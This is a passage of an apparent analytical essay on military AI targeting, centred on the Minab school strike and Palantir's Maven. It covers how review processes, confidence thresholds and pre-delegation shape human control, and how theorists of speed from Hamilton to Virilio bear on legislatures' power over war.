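Officials' account of AI's role has changed since the spring. In March, they told the *New York Times* that the error was unlikely to be the result of new technology and called it human error in wartime. The Arms Control Association also reported a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. By September, officials were listing overreliance on AI among several causes. The school was on file as a military site because the data was old, and reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody corrected the file. The published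 accounts contain no evidence that software misidentified the school as a base from an image.

On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it. The mission also concluded that they had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting something civilian. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

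The officials' explanation is an uncorrected database entry, while the mission's is faulty intelligence about a commander. Both might be right, because an old classification could have made a report about a commander seem plausible. The difference matters for control because reviewers could have checked the building at any time over several years, but might have had only minutes to check a report that a commander had just arrived.

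The American process has several stages of review, which protect civilians only if one stage can catch what another misses. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors and work from separate evidence, all three will miss the same error 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If all three consult the same outdated entry, they may all miss the resulting error every time. Minab looks more like the second case, and another approval would not have helped unless the approver had checked a recent image.

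More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the targets against current images. If a current image of each first-day target had been available and had taken five minutes to inspect, checking 1,000 targets would have taken about 83 hours of work, or just over four hours for 20 analysts. The attack had been in preparation for months, so this would have been a small delay.

The public still does not know who approved the Iran school strike, what images they opened or how long they had. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials had nearly finished their report months earlier, but advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the congressional elections at the earliest. Even full disclosure may not always reveal AI's part in a strike. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir,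 2026), an essay arguing that governments are adopting military AI too fast, reports that the Pentagon could not determine whether AI had been used in reported strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024.

### Whether software gives people more time to think

The day before the UN mission published its findings, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, whose staff were best placed to describe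 how the reviews worked.

Admiral Cooper made the opposite case in March, saying that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." This is sensible, since a lawyer who no longer spends an hour collecting documents could spend that hour reading them. But a commander can also use the hour to strike more targets, and the orders before 28 February pushed staff in that direction. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the current approach amounts to sprinting with scissors.

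A War on the Rocks article argues that the present model of oversight cannot work at this speed and proposes using AI to strengthen it. Software could remind a commander of similar past strikes or warn that an ally would object, and a separate system could argue against each proposed target. People would still have to decide what was worth doing. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. No database could settle whether to kill an enemy commander if doing so would also end secret ceasefire talks.

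The same article concedes that software sorting the options may determine which ones a commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning could use up the time the machine saved.

Palantir has already built something like the proposed check. After Minab, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had caught some anomalies. There are no published figures for how many errors they miss. If they catch most outdated entries, fewer schools will reach the target list. But staff who wrongly expected Maven to warn them before Minab will now have more reason to expect it, and may check targets even less carefully when no warning appears.

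### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Campaigners popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013, when the British group Article 36 used it to argue against autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Under their definition, people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and operators must have trained on it. The definition covers information and competence well, but it covers time less fully and barely addresses whether an operator can refuse without being punished.

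Hepworth and colleagues consider the idea too restrictive for armed forces because, they argue, it assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage their every move. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the aim, decides how much risk is acceptable and sets limits, much as with human subordinates. The commander then monitors the results instead of approving each action. They acknowledge that the comparison with subordinates is imperfect, and answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles involved.

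Deciding in advance what a system may attack works better for a drone swarm or a missile-defence battery than for a list of buildings. The commander who makes that decision needs the same things as someone who reviews each target, but needs them earlier. The commander must know how the system fails, have time to think through the likely cases and be able to reject a system they do not trust.

Command also depends on feedback, which can come too late. The aim on 28 February was clear, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But having a clear aim could not correct a false entry in a database, and monitoring would have revealed the mistake only after the missiles had landed. Control over individual targets works better for buildings, because they do not move while someone checks them. A commander can still help by forbidding strikes on any site without a recent image,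 provided that someone must look at the image and can remove the site from the list.

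## Which level of command decides

An order forbidding strikes on any site without a recent image binds every officer who later works from the target list. Armed forces have long argued about how much superiors should decide through such orders and how much they should leave to the people fighting. Some people predict that AI will move control up the hierarchy, because shared data will let headquarters direct small units. Others expect the pace of fighting to force decisions down to small units or into machines.

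Most Western armed forces say they favour mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose the means. It began in the Prussian army. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals adopted it mainly because nineteenth-century armies moved too fast, over too great a distance, for one person to direct a battle. German units still used it in the Second World War. *The Command or Control Dilemma* (Roman, 1997) reports that they often counterattacked within 30 minutes of losing a position, while American, British, Russian and French units usually took hours. If armies needed mission command because communications were slow, faster communications might end it. The American officer Robert Bateman predicted in 1996 that it would disappear along with the last company that had no digital equipment.

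### How control could move up

Suppose a rocket battery spots an enemy launcher that will drive away in 10 minutes. The battery commander can check the target in 3 minutes. Division headquarters used to need 20 minutes to collect the reports, so it left such decisions to battery commanders. If shared software cuts that to 6 minutes, headquarters can make the decision itself. It may make a better one if, say, it knows that a friendly patrol is hiding near the launcher.

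The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* compares centralized command to a computer in a penthouse that regulates the temperature of every room in the building. This style of command works only while headquarters can communicate with its units. If jamming cuts the link for 15 minutes, the battery commander has to decide alone or let the launcher escape. Headquarters also needs enough people. If 30 platoons each need a two-minute decision every ten minutes, making those decisions will take all the time of six officers. Superiors are therefore most likely to keep the decisions that are few and where a mistake would be serious, such as a strike beside an embassy.

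### Helicopters over Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, helicopters and radios let senior officers watch small battles and intervene in them. The US military had one radio for every 38.6 soldiers in the Second World War and one for every 4.5 in Vietnam, according to Roman. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016) describes a battalion commander fighting in the bush while his brigade, division and corps commanders circled overhead, offering advice or giving orders. The White House could also reach him by telephone.

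An officer in a helicopter could see where neighbouring units were and send them to help, but forest canopy hid much of the ground from him, and his questions took up the time of the commander below. If three superiors each wanted a two-minute report every ten minutes, the battalion commander would spend six of those minutes talking to them.

In *Command in War*, van Creveld (1987) treats the history of command as an endless search for certainty, in which helicopters brought new limits as well as new possibilities. Roman summarises his argument as saying that centralising control reduces uncertainty at the top and increases it at the bottom. The general in the helicopter knows more about the battle, but the officer on the ground no longer knows whether his own orders will stand. Drone video now gives a general a similar view from a desk. In *Crack in the Foundation*, McMaster (2003) disputed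 the assumption that information technology would lift the fog of war. A clear picture of a few trucks can make a general overconfident about the rest of the battlefield.

Yet more information has sometimes led superiors to interfere less. Rear Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, remembered the "long distance screwdriver" of remote interference from Vietnam. He sent his superiors masses of information, and Roman reports that they mostly left him alone. During American naval operations in the Persian Gulf later that decade, the admiral on the scene, his superior in Florida and officials in Washington all used the same picture of events. The Florida commander found that officials in Washington felt less need to bypass him. Both operations were small, and the evidence comes from the commanders themselves. Still, they suggest that superiors sometimes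 interfere because they are anxious about what is happening, and that sharing information can relieve that anxiety. General Patton described another motive in his diary, where he wrote of "a terrible temptation to interfere."

### How control could move down

The opposite prediction is that decisions will move to lower levels of command, because headquarters is sometimes too slow, too busy or out of contact. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that cyberattacks and contested radio frequencies may make AI more useful to units at the front. Hepworth and colleagues also expect command to become more decentralised, because there is now too much information for a few people to handle.

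In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in 2028. The commander uses drone and satellite data to pick the ground that will protect his flank, and sends a platoon there. Software suggests where the platoon could ambush the enemy, and the platoon's leader refines the plan. Jensen and Kwon think soldiers could eventually give orders to a swarm of drones in the same way, by stating the aim, the limits and their preferences. The swarm would need enough shared context to interpret the order. Without it, a drone told to "hold the bridge" may not know, as a lieutenant would, that it shouldn't blow the bridge up.

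Jensen and Kwon describe mission-type orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* calls such formulas almost meaningless, since even Russia's rigid system leaves execution to subordinates. By that standard, a drone team gains very little control by choosing its own route to a target that headquarters picked. It would gain more if it could decide that the target was not worth attacking.

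Small units also need software that runs without a link to headquarters. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) finds that most AI planning tools serve senior commanders and large staffs. Corbett is building a prototype for squads and platoons that runs on a $4,000 to $5,000 computer and must return a result within six hours. Six hours might suit a planned attack, but it is far too slow for an ambush.

### Pre-delegation in ship air defence

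Decisions can also move to an earlier time. A ship's defence against missiles shows how pre-delegation works, because the crew may have about a minute to respond. Aboard a typical modern warship, the process might run as follows:

1. Superiors issue rules of engagement, which state when the ship may fire in self-defence.
2. The captain and weapons officers set a zone around the ship and the threat criteria, such as speed, height, course and failure to answer an identification signal.
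3. The captain chooses the mode. In manual mode an operator approves each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires at anything in the zone that meets the criteria.
4. The system tracks approaching objects, compares them with the criteria, selects a weapon and fires. If an object keeps coming, it can fire again.
5. The crew watch the tracks, and can block firing or switch back to manual mode.

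Paul Scharre describes a broadly similar arrangement on American warships in *Army of None*.

In a hypothetical example, an object flying at 300 metres a second enters a 24-kilometre zone around a ship, which it will reach in 80 seconds. The ship's system fires after 10 seconds, but the operator needs 25 seconds to realise that the object is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. He is too late to stop the first shot, though he may prevent a second. The captain had hours beforehand to exclude the jets' return route from the zone, but an enemy missile could then have come through that gap.

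In automatic mode, the captain has most of the control and exercises it before any target appears. He can do this because a missile attack, unlike a nuclear crisis, is fairly easy to describe in advance.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

Software that nominates targets has settings, and a small change to one can matter more than hundreds of individual approvals. One such setting might be the confidence score above which the system nominates an object it has detected.

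| Threshold | Objects nominated | Real targets | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| 80% | 800 | 720 | 80 | 10% |

Lowering the threshold doubles the nominations from 400 to 800 and quadruples the errors from 20 to 80, because the added objects are the doubtful ones. It also halves the time that twenty reviewers working eight hours have for each object, from 24 minutes to 12. If they catch 80% of the errors in the longer reviews and 60% in the shorter ones, the number they miss rises from 4 to 32.

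A threshold also implies a judgment about how bad a mistake is. If a correct strike earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, an object with confidence *t* is just worth striking when

c = t / (1 − t).

At 90%, *c* is 9, and at 80% it is 4. If the scores are accurate and nobody reviews the nominations, whoever lowers the threshold from 90% to 80% is treating a wrong strike as less than half as bad as before. A commander might have good reasons to lower it when enemy missiles are about to hit a city, but a technician might also lower it to make the system look more productive.

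In the Israeli officers' account of Lavender, the cut-off score was a threshold of this kind. They also told Yuval Abraham that the army had decided in advance how many civilians it could kill to hit a junior militant, at one point 15 or 20. The Israeli military said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. If the officers were right, the person approving a strike was mostly applying a limit that someone else had set.

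People who maintain a no-strike list or label a model's training images exercise the same kind of early control. If labellers tag every lorry carrying a long tube as a rocket launcher, analysts may later have to rule out many lorries carrying drainage pipes. Default rankings, some set by suppliers, determine which options a busy planner sees first.

Corbett's prototype uses numerical rewards to set trade-offs between killing enemies and protecting friendly soldiers. It learns by trial and error in a simulated fight between two squads of about ten soldiers each. It earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and loses 0.5 for each friendly death. Ignoring smaller rewards, such as those for movement, a plan that kills all ten enemies and loses five friendly soldiers scores 5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 7 points. A plan that kills four enemies and loses nobody scores 1.8.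 If the penalty for each friendly death were 2 points instead, the first plan would score −0.5 and the second would score higher. The published list of rewards has no entry for civilian deaths. A lieutenant who sees only the recommended route would not know how the plans were scored or that the list omits civilian deaths.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, wants people to exercise control early, by influencing how a system frames a problem, which thresholds it uses and what it aims to achieve. She argues that legal and ethical limits work better when built into the design than when applied through occasional outside reviews. Building limits in could make them more consistent, but outsiders cannot easily challenge a limit in software, and an error in it would affect every unit that uses the system.

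Some of these settings may not be deliberate choices. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, gains decision rights when it selects which sources to consult. Often no one in the organisation has explicitly decided to grant those rights. If an agent checks radar data but not a list of hospitals, the commander loses some control without anyone else gaining it.

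Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain, describes another form of centralisation in an essay for the Modern War Institute. If leaders at every level consult the same model, they may all decide for themselves and still reach the same conclusion. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools the model could fool every company at once. Lipsky proposes first teaching officers to plan without AI, then giving them deliberately faulty models in exercises to see whether they notice.

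### Evidence from exercises and war

Recent American exercises show that staff work is changing, but not that authority has moved between levels of command. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), which draws on four years of observing the 18th Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting, finds that staff spend less time assembling a picture of the battlefield and more time judging what it means. In the Ivy Sting exercises, the Army went from connecting one firing system with one command post to connecting three firing systems with six command posts. Those links could let a general direct a gun crew, or let the crew find targets without asking the general.

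The US Army treats the matter as open. A list of research questions in Air University's *Mission Command* includes how AI improves or degrades subordinates' initiative, and cites a 2025 paper warning that initiative may suffer when every level receives the same data at the same time. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose giving each level different information. AI would condense reports going up and guidance going down. A general would not have to watch every platoon, but the software would help decide which information does not reach him. Roman wanted nearly the opposite, with all levels sharing one picture and subordinates free to act on it.

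The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan provide some evidence for each prediction, though little about AI. The Strategy Bridge describes large staffs overseeing individual platoons, as the first prediction would suggest when communications are good and the enemy cannot jam them. But it also describes a division commander in the 2003 invasion of Iraq who was 24 hours ahead of the picture at higher headquarters, so headquarters could hardly have directed him closely.

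Observers have credited Ukraine's decentralised command with much of its early success against Russia. The quick strikes by its drone pilots fit the prediction that speed pushes decisions down to lower levels of command. But Ukraine had adopted this style of command before AI-enabled targeting became widespread, so AI cannot be the main cause. Public accounts of the Iran war do not appear to give the ranks of the officers who approved the 4,000 targets that emerged during the fighting.

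An army's habits may affect which level of command decides more than its equipment does. *Command Concepts*, a RAND study by Builder, Bankes and Nordin, concluded that commanders' ideas are more important than their computers and communications. The French Army has observed that centralising digital tools can discourage subordinates from acting on their own. An army that already distrusts its lieutenants will probably use Maven to watch them, while one that trusts them may let them use it without close supervision. Exercises like Ivy Sting could test this if the organisers recorded the rank of everyone who approved or overruled a strike, jammed the network halfway through, and compared the two halves.

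## Theories of speed and political power

Faster decisions may move control up or down the ranks of an army. Political theorists argue more broadly that speed moves power between branches of government, particularly away from legislatures. If they are right, legislatures began losing control long before armed forces had AI.

### Hamilton on dispatch

Alexander Hamilton, who admired fast government, made an early version of this argument in *The Federalist 70* (1788). He wrote it to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, which gave executive power to one president instead of a council. He argued that "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" (promptness) mark one man's work far more than any larger group's.

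Hamilton thought groups were slow because their members disagree. Members may oppose a plan on its merits, or simply because they had no part in making it. He thought such quarrels only do harm in an executive, but in a legislature they encourage deliberation and restrain the majority, so a quick decision there is "oftener an evil than a benefit". He therefore wanted the executive to act quickly and the legislature to act slowly. The president would conduct wars quickly, but only the legislature could declare them, as Hamilton had pointed out in the previous essay.

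Evidence that councils act as quickly as presidents in emergencies would count against Hamilton. His own historical evidence was thin. He cited the Achaeans of ancient Greece, who tried two chief magistrates and went back to one, and the quarrels between Rome's two consuls. But he admitted he was astonished that the consuls had not quarrelled more. He attributed this partly to their habit of dividing the work, with one governing Rome while the other commanded in the provinces, an arrangement in which both can act quickly.

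Hamilton's list also includes secrecy, which can shut out a legislature even when the president acts slowly. He thought a single executive was easier to hold responsible than a council, because council members can blame one another and leave the public unsure whom to punish. If he was right, letting one person make fast decisions need not end political control, as long as others can find out afterwards what that person did.

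### Virilio's *Speed and Politics*

In *Speed and Politics*, the French urbanist Paul Virilio (1977) argued that political power rests on speed. He called the study of speed "dromology", from the Greek word for a racecourse, and wrote that "there is no democracy, only dromocracy", meaning rule by those who control movement. He later told John Armitage, in *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, that possessing territory depends first on movement and only secondarily on laws and contracts.

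Virilio thought the power that comes from speed had military origins. *Beyond Postmodernism?*, by Armitage, contrasts his military history with Marx's materialist one. Medieval city walls slowed attackers and let rulers control who moved through the streets. More mobile weapons then made the walls useless, and power passed to whoever could move forces across open space. Virilio's model for this kind of power was the "fleet in being", a navy that constrains its enemies because it might appear anywhere. He argued that England became the first great industrial nation by building ever faster engines to keep its lead at sea. Each new engine soon had to be replaced by a faster one, and people without access to such engines fell behind.

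The end of the book is about how much time governments have to make political decisions. Virilio wrote that in the early 1940s Paris was six days from the border on foot, three hours by car and one hour by plane. By 1977 a missile could cover the distance in minutes. Distance had given governments time to think, and he expected faster weapons to eliminate that time in two stages. First, power would concentrate in the head of state, because there would be no time to consult anyone else. Then even the head of state would have too little time, and computers would make the decision. His main evidence was the shrinking warning time for a nuclear attack.

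His theory only partly supports the claim that speed transfers control to those who hold the technology, because in his account leaders gain power at first, but eventually nobody can use that power.

States have sometimes given up speed, and leaders have sometimes recovered lost time, which counts against Virilio's theory. He used the supersonic airliner Concorde as an example of a race so expensive that rich states had to join forces to stay in it. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and no airline has carried passengers faster than sound since. Virilio also described how the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, which would have required letting junior officers fire without waiting for orders. He considered this relief temporary because missiles kept improving, but the agreement shows that leaders could sometimes negotiate for more time.

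Faster communication can also help a leader keep control. Virilio quotes an account of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war in which American aircraft suddenly changed course after Israel attacked an American ship. President Johnson used the hot line to explain the movement to Moscow before anyone there mistook it for an attack. Virilio compares leaders in such crises to test pilots manoeuvring within a very narrow margin. Johnson was under that kind of pressure, but he would have had less control without the hot line.

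### Wolin, Scheuerman and Rosa on slow institutions

The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin was more concerned with what happens before a vote. In *What Time Is It?* (1997), he argued that democratic politics needs a leisurely pace because people have legitimate differences and must work through them. The economy and popular culture move faster, constantly replacing old things with new ones. Decisions made at that pace come before people have negotiated their differences, so dissenters lose influence even if the legislature votes on time.

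Wolin would be wrong if deeply divided groups could reach fair agreements as well in a day as in a month. His case would also be weaker if extra time merely prolonged their arguments. Some legislatures have debated the same issue for decades without either side changing its position, so time is probably necessary but not sufficient for fair agreement.

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman argues that rapid social change shifts power to the executive. He says traditional liberal thinkers saw legislatures as making general rules for the future, courts as judging past events, and executives as dealing with the present. Rules for the future work best when the future is fairly predictable. When society changes quickly, statutes go out of date, and legislators often respond by giving the executive broad discretion to fill the gaps.

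Suppose a law takes two years to write and pass, and describes the world accurately for ten years after drafting begins. It is then useful for eight years. If conditions change so fast that the description stays accurate for only three years, the law is useful for one. Officials have to improvise the rest of the time, even without an emergency or a deadline. This could happen with a law that regulates a particular kind of targeting software.

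A legislature that kept its powers through a long period of rapid change would count against Scheuerman's argument. Democracies with similar technology give their parliaments different powers over war, which suggests that constitutions matter too. Kings dominated assemblies when messages travelled by horse, so a slow society does not guarantee a strong legislature. Scheuerman did not think acceleration doomed liberal democracy, and he called for institutions to adapt.

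The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa added the idea that institutions speed up at different rates. In *Social Acceleration* (2005), he distinguished faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, each of which can drive the others. Markets and technologies can speed up much more than democratic decisions, which may even slow down because people in more diverse societies need longer to agree. Politicians then react to events instead of directing them, and decisions move to executives, courts, experts and markets.

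Financial regulation offers an example of slow institutions governing fast systems without matching their speed, which would count against Rosa. Virilio, in Armitage's account, blamed the 1987 stock market crash on automated trading. American regulators responded with circuit breakers, which stop all trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the main share index stops trading for 15 minutes. The regulators took months to write rules that now interrupt trades made in thousandths of a second. The comparison with war is limited, however, because nobody can make two armies stop at once, as a stock exchange can with its traders.

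### Der Derian on diplomacy

James Der Derian, an American scholar of international relations, applied Virilio's ideas to dealings between states. In *The (S)pace of International Relations* (1990), he argued that pace was displacing physical space as a source of power. Leaders can see distant events almost immediately by satellite and use simulations to learn what to expect. Diplomats used to interpret a foreign government's actions before their own leaders responded, but leaders who react directly to a screen skip that step.

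In *Virtuous War* (2001), Der Derian described how technology lets a state use force from a distance with few casualties of its own. This can weaken political control in another way, because voters who lose no relatives have less reason to question a war and may not object even if they have months to do so.

Evidence that slow communication caused more misunderstandings than it prevented would weaken Der Derian's argument about diplomacy. In one famous case, American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Belgium, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Fast messages help leaders control their own forces, so his argument is strongest where leaders react to an opponent they do not understand.

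### The argument they share

These writers have different explanations, and none of them makes exactly the same case. Put together, though, their work suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Faster weapons, communications and markets shorten the time in which a decision can still change events.
2. A body whose members disagree needs longer to decide than one person does, and cannot hurry much without giving up deliberation.
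3. When the time available is too short for that body, someone faster decides instead.
4. The person who decides gains the control that the slower body loses.

The premise that deadlines are shorter is true for some decisions and doubtful for others. An incoming missile leaves little time to decide, whatever the constitution requires. Leaders can take much longer to decide whether to start a war, as the long preparations for the attack on Iran show. Those who call such a decision urgent may have created the urgency themselves.

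Hamilton and Wolin give good reasons to think that disagreement takes time, but disagreement slows a legislature more than its size does. The US Congress has hundreds of members, yet it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with only one member voting against. A large legislature can also let a small committee act for it, or decide in advance what should happen in an emergency. It loses some deliberation either way, but much less than if it took no part.

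When a legislature is slow to decide, the law determines whether the executive can act in the meantime. The executive must wait if the law requires prior approval, but it can proceed if the law lets it act until the legislature objects.

Legislatures may also defer to the executive when they have plenty of time. In *Virilio's Parting Song*, Karatzogianni and Robinson discuss Virilio's late argument that instant media spread the same fear to everyone at once, replacing debate with shared emotion. They apply it to France after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when the president sought emergency powers and met almost no opposition. France kept renewing the state of emergency for about two years, then put many of its powers into permanent law. Shock and haste might explain the first vote, but legislators had months to think before the later renewals, so fear or agreement with the policy explains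 their continued support better than a lack of time.

The premise that the faster person gains control is the weakest of the four. Virilio rejected it for the highest speeds, at which he expected machines to leave even a president with no real decision to make. The premise is often true at lower speeds. For example, a president who can start a military campaign before legislators meet gains some control at their expense, even if the campaign later fails.

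### Kellner's objection

Douglas Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, calls Virilio a military-technological determinist because he treats military technology as the force that drives history, much as some Marxists treat the economy. Kellner thinks this leaves out the companies that develop technology for profit and the people who struggle over how to use it. His main example is the computer, whose military origins did not determine its later use. Armed forces paid for much of its early development, when computers were large machines that big organisations controlled. People later used personal computers and the internet, which also had military origins, to organise and argue.

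Virilio had answers to some criticisms of his theory. In a passage Kellner quotes, he said he was trying to reveal tendencies and did not claim to define the situation. He also said he was fighting against the disappearance of politics, which would make little sense if he thought that disappearance was inevitable. Armitage says he wanted a political economy of speed in addition to one of wealth, so he did not think money was irrelevant. Kellner himself notes that dromology covers what slows things down as well as what speeds them up, including defences that slow an attack and laws that slow harmful actions.

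These replies soften the theory but do not remove the objection. Virilio says little about who would slow technology down or how they would win enough support. Concorde illustrates the problem, since its operators gave up speed largely because it cost too much. However, Kellner was too hopeful about technology in places. Writing in the late 1990s, he saw signs of a softer capitalism built on smaller and more flexible machines, although he also warned of near-monopolies in software. Today's military AI depends heavily on a few large suppliers. These suppliers often developed their technology for civilian customers before selling it to armed forces, which also conflicts with Virilio's account of technology's military origins.

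### Connolly's defence of speed

William Connolly, an American political theorist, accepted that speed could endanger democracy but denied that slowness protected it. In *Neuropolitics* (2002), he argued that people in slow, settled societies can easily mistake their own customs for the natural order. Faster travel and communication expose them to other ways of living, which can make them less certain and more willing to accept difference. People with little influence at home can also find allies abroad.

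Wolin could reply that contact does not replace the time people need to reach agreement. Contact can also produce a backlash, a danger Connolly recognised. Karatzogianni and Robinson describe how frightened people retreat into cliques and try to drive outsiders away. Both reactions are plausible, and which one prevails probably depends on how secure people feel.

The benefits Connolly sees in speed build up over years, as people meet strangers and change their minds. A faster strike gives legislators and civilians no such contact. His argument is a good reason not to treat every slow institution as democratic, but it gives little support for spending less time on decisions about force.

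### Delay as power

Hamilton cited the Roman dictator, a magistrate with emergency powers, as proof that republics sometimes need one energetic leader. Yet one of Rome's best-known dictators, Quintus Fabius Maximus, became famous for delay. Although he had the authority to act quickly after Hannibal invaded Italy, Fabius avoided battle and tried to wear the invaders down.

Similarly, the result of a siege depends on who can hold out longer, although faster guns might end it sooner. If a garrison has food for 90 days, besiegers who can stay for 120 can win by surrounding the city and waiting. If they can stay for only 60, the garrison wins by waiting.

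In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 senators can use a filibuster to keep most bills from a final vote, because ending debate takes 60 votes. A president can veto a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays. If Congress adjourns during that period and so prevents the bill's return, the president can also block it by leaving it unsigned.

In each of these cases, who benefits from delay depends on what happens if nobody acts. A bill does not become law until it passes, so delay helps its opponents. An air campaign already under way continues until someone stops it, so delay helps its supporters.

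A legislature might need 30 days to debate a planned 20-day air campaign. If the executive needs approval before it starts, the campaign cannot begin for at least 30 days. If the executive can start at once and must stop only when the legislature votes against the campaign, the campaign ends ten days before the vote. The rule therefore determines which body has the advantage, even though each works at the same speed in both cases.

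Theorists of acceleration can answer that rules requiring approval become harder to justify as threats speed up. Few people would want a crew to seek a parliamentary vote before shooting down a missile. Governments may then extend the exception for missile defence to operations that could have waited for a vote. Speed could plausibly weaken a legislature in this way, but only if people accept that those operations are comparable to missile defence.

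### Absolute speed, relative speed and the timetable

Absolute speed is how fast something happens by the clock, and relative speed is how fast one side acts compared with another. Suppose a decision is due in 40 days, and an executive needs 2 days to make it while a legislature needs 30. If all three figures halve, both bodies can still decide in time. If only the deadline halves, to 20 days, the legislature is 10 days too late. Rosa's idea of institutions falling out of step describes this problem better than "acceleration" does.

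Virilio later concentrated on the speed of light, which he treated as an absolute limit. A signal travelling at that speed could cover the 20,000 kilometres to the other side of the world in about 0.07 seconds. Once both sides can communicate almost that quickly, faster transmission gives neither much advantage. Most of the remaining delay comes from people reading, thinking and arguing, so a state that wants to be faster has to automate some of that work.

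Being faster than an opponent can be an advantage even when the overall increase in speed harms everyone. Karatzogianni and Robinson find both ideas in Virilio, who thought the overall effects were devastating.

The side with the fastest machines does not always move most freely. Virilio told Armitage that automated war from a distance was "terribly weak in the face of terrorism". He gave the example of Palestinian boys who successfully harassed one of the world's best armies because they were free to move.

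Control of the timetable is a separate power to decide when others first see a proposal, how long they have to consider it, and what happens when the time runs out. It does not depend on acting quickly. An adviser who holds back a finished plan until two hours before the deadline shuts the minister out of the decision.

The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy:

| Why the legislature is too late | Example | What could help |
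|---|---|---|
| Events move too fast for any debate | A missile is minutes away | Rules set beforehand |
| The executive works faster | Ministers have all the data while a committee is still asking for it | More staff and direct access to data |
| The executive controls the timetable | Ministers keep a plan secret for two months | A legal right to see plans early |

Investigators could often tell these cases apart by asking when each body first learned of a proposal and who or what set the deadline. Speed is a good explanation if an enemy attack set the deadline, but a poor one if the president wanted to give a speech on a particular day.

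### The theories applied to military AI

Recent writers on military AI have borrowed from Virilio selectively. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) begins with his argument that every technology brings its own kind of accident, as the invention of the ship brought the shipwreck. According to Kellner, Virilio suggested that science museums add a hall of accidents beside each hall of machines. For targeting software, the accident might be one false entry that sends missiles to many wrong places before anyone notices. Officials have time to look for such failures before they approve a system.

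Csernatoni and colleagues also argue that stories about unstoppable AI serve the governments and companies that promote it. Kellner's objection that technology does not determine history is also useful against these stories, because a minister who believes that it does may never ask for a delay.

Anisha Mohammed's essay in the Oxford Political Review describes a similar pressure, though it does not mention these theorists. She writes that hesitation once gave leaders time to justify their choices and hear dissent. When software presents a recommendation with high confidence, disagreement can look reckless and delay can look incompetent. A minister with six hours to decide might therefore answer in one, even though neither the weapons nor the enemy required it. Mohammed also points out that courts, inquiries and journalists have changed how governments conduct operations without stopping individual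 strikes. She argues that faster operations also leave less time for this scrutiny, but she gives no measurements.

Marijn Hoijtink, a contributor to the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, looks at the time between developing a system and using it in war. Politicians, officers and technology companies have described Ukraine as a laboratory for new weapons, and Western armed forces have set up separate offices to avoid their normal bureaucracy. Hoijtink argues that this enthusiasm for experiments makes it harder to distinguish testing a weapon from using it, and makes failure hard to criticise because supporters can always present a failure as a lesson for the next attempt.

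Her evidence is mostly what these people say they want, and it does not show how much shorter reviews have become. But slow institutions should have an advantage at the stage she describes, because nobody is under fire and a legislature can refuse to pay. A committee that needs six months to examine a new targeting system can do so before the system enters service, unless the army has already sent it to the front as an experiment.

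## Leaders, legislatures and courts in fast campaigns

Elected leaders, legislators and judges decide whether to start a war, what limits to put on it, and afterwards whether the armed forces acted lawfully and wisely. Faster targeting could leave less time for each of these decisions, but the record of the Iran war differs among the three.

### Starting a war

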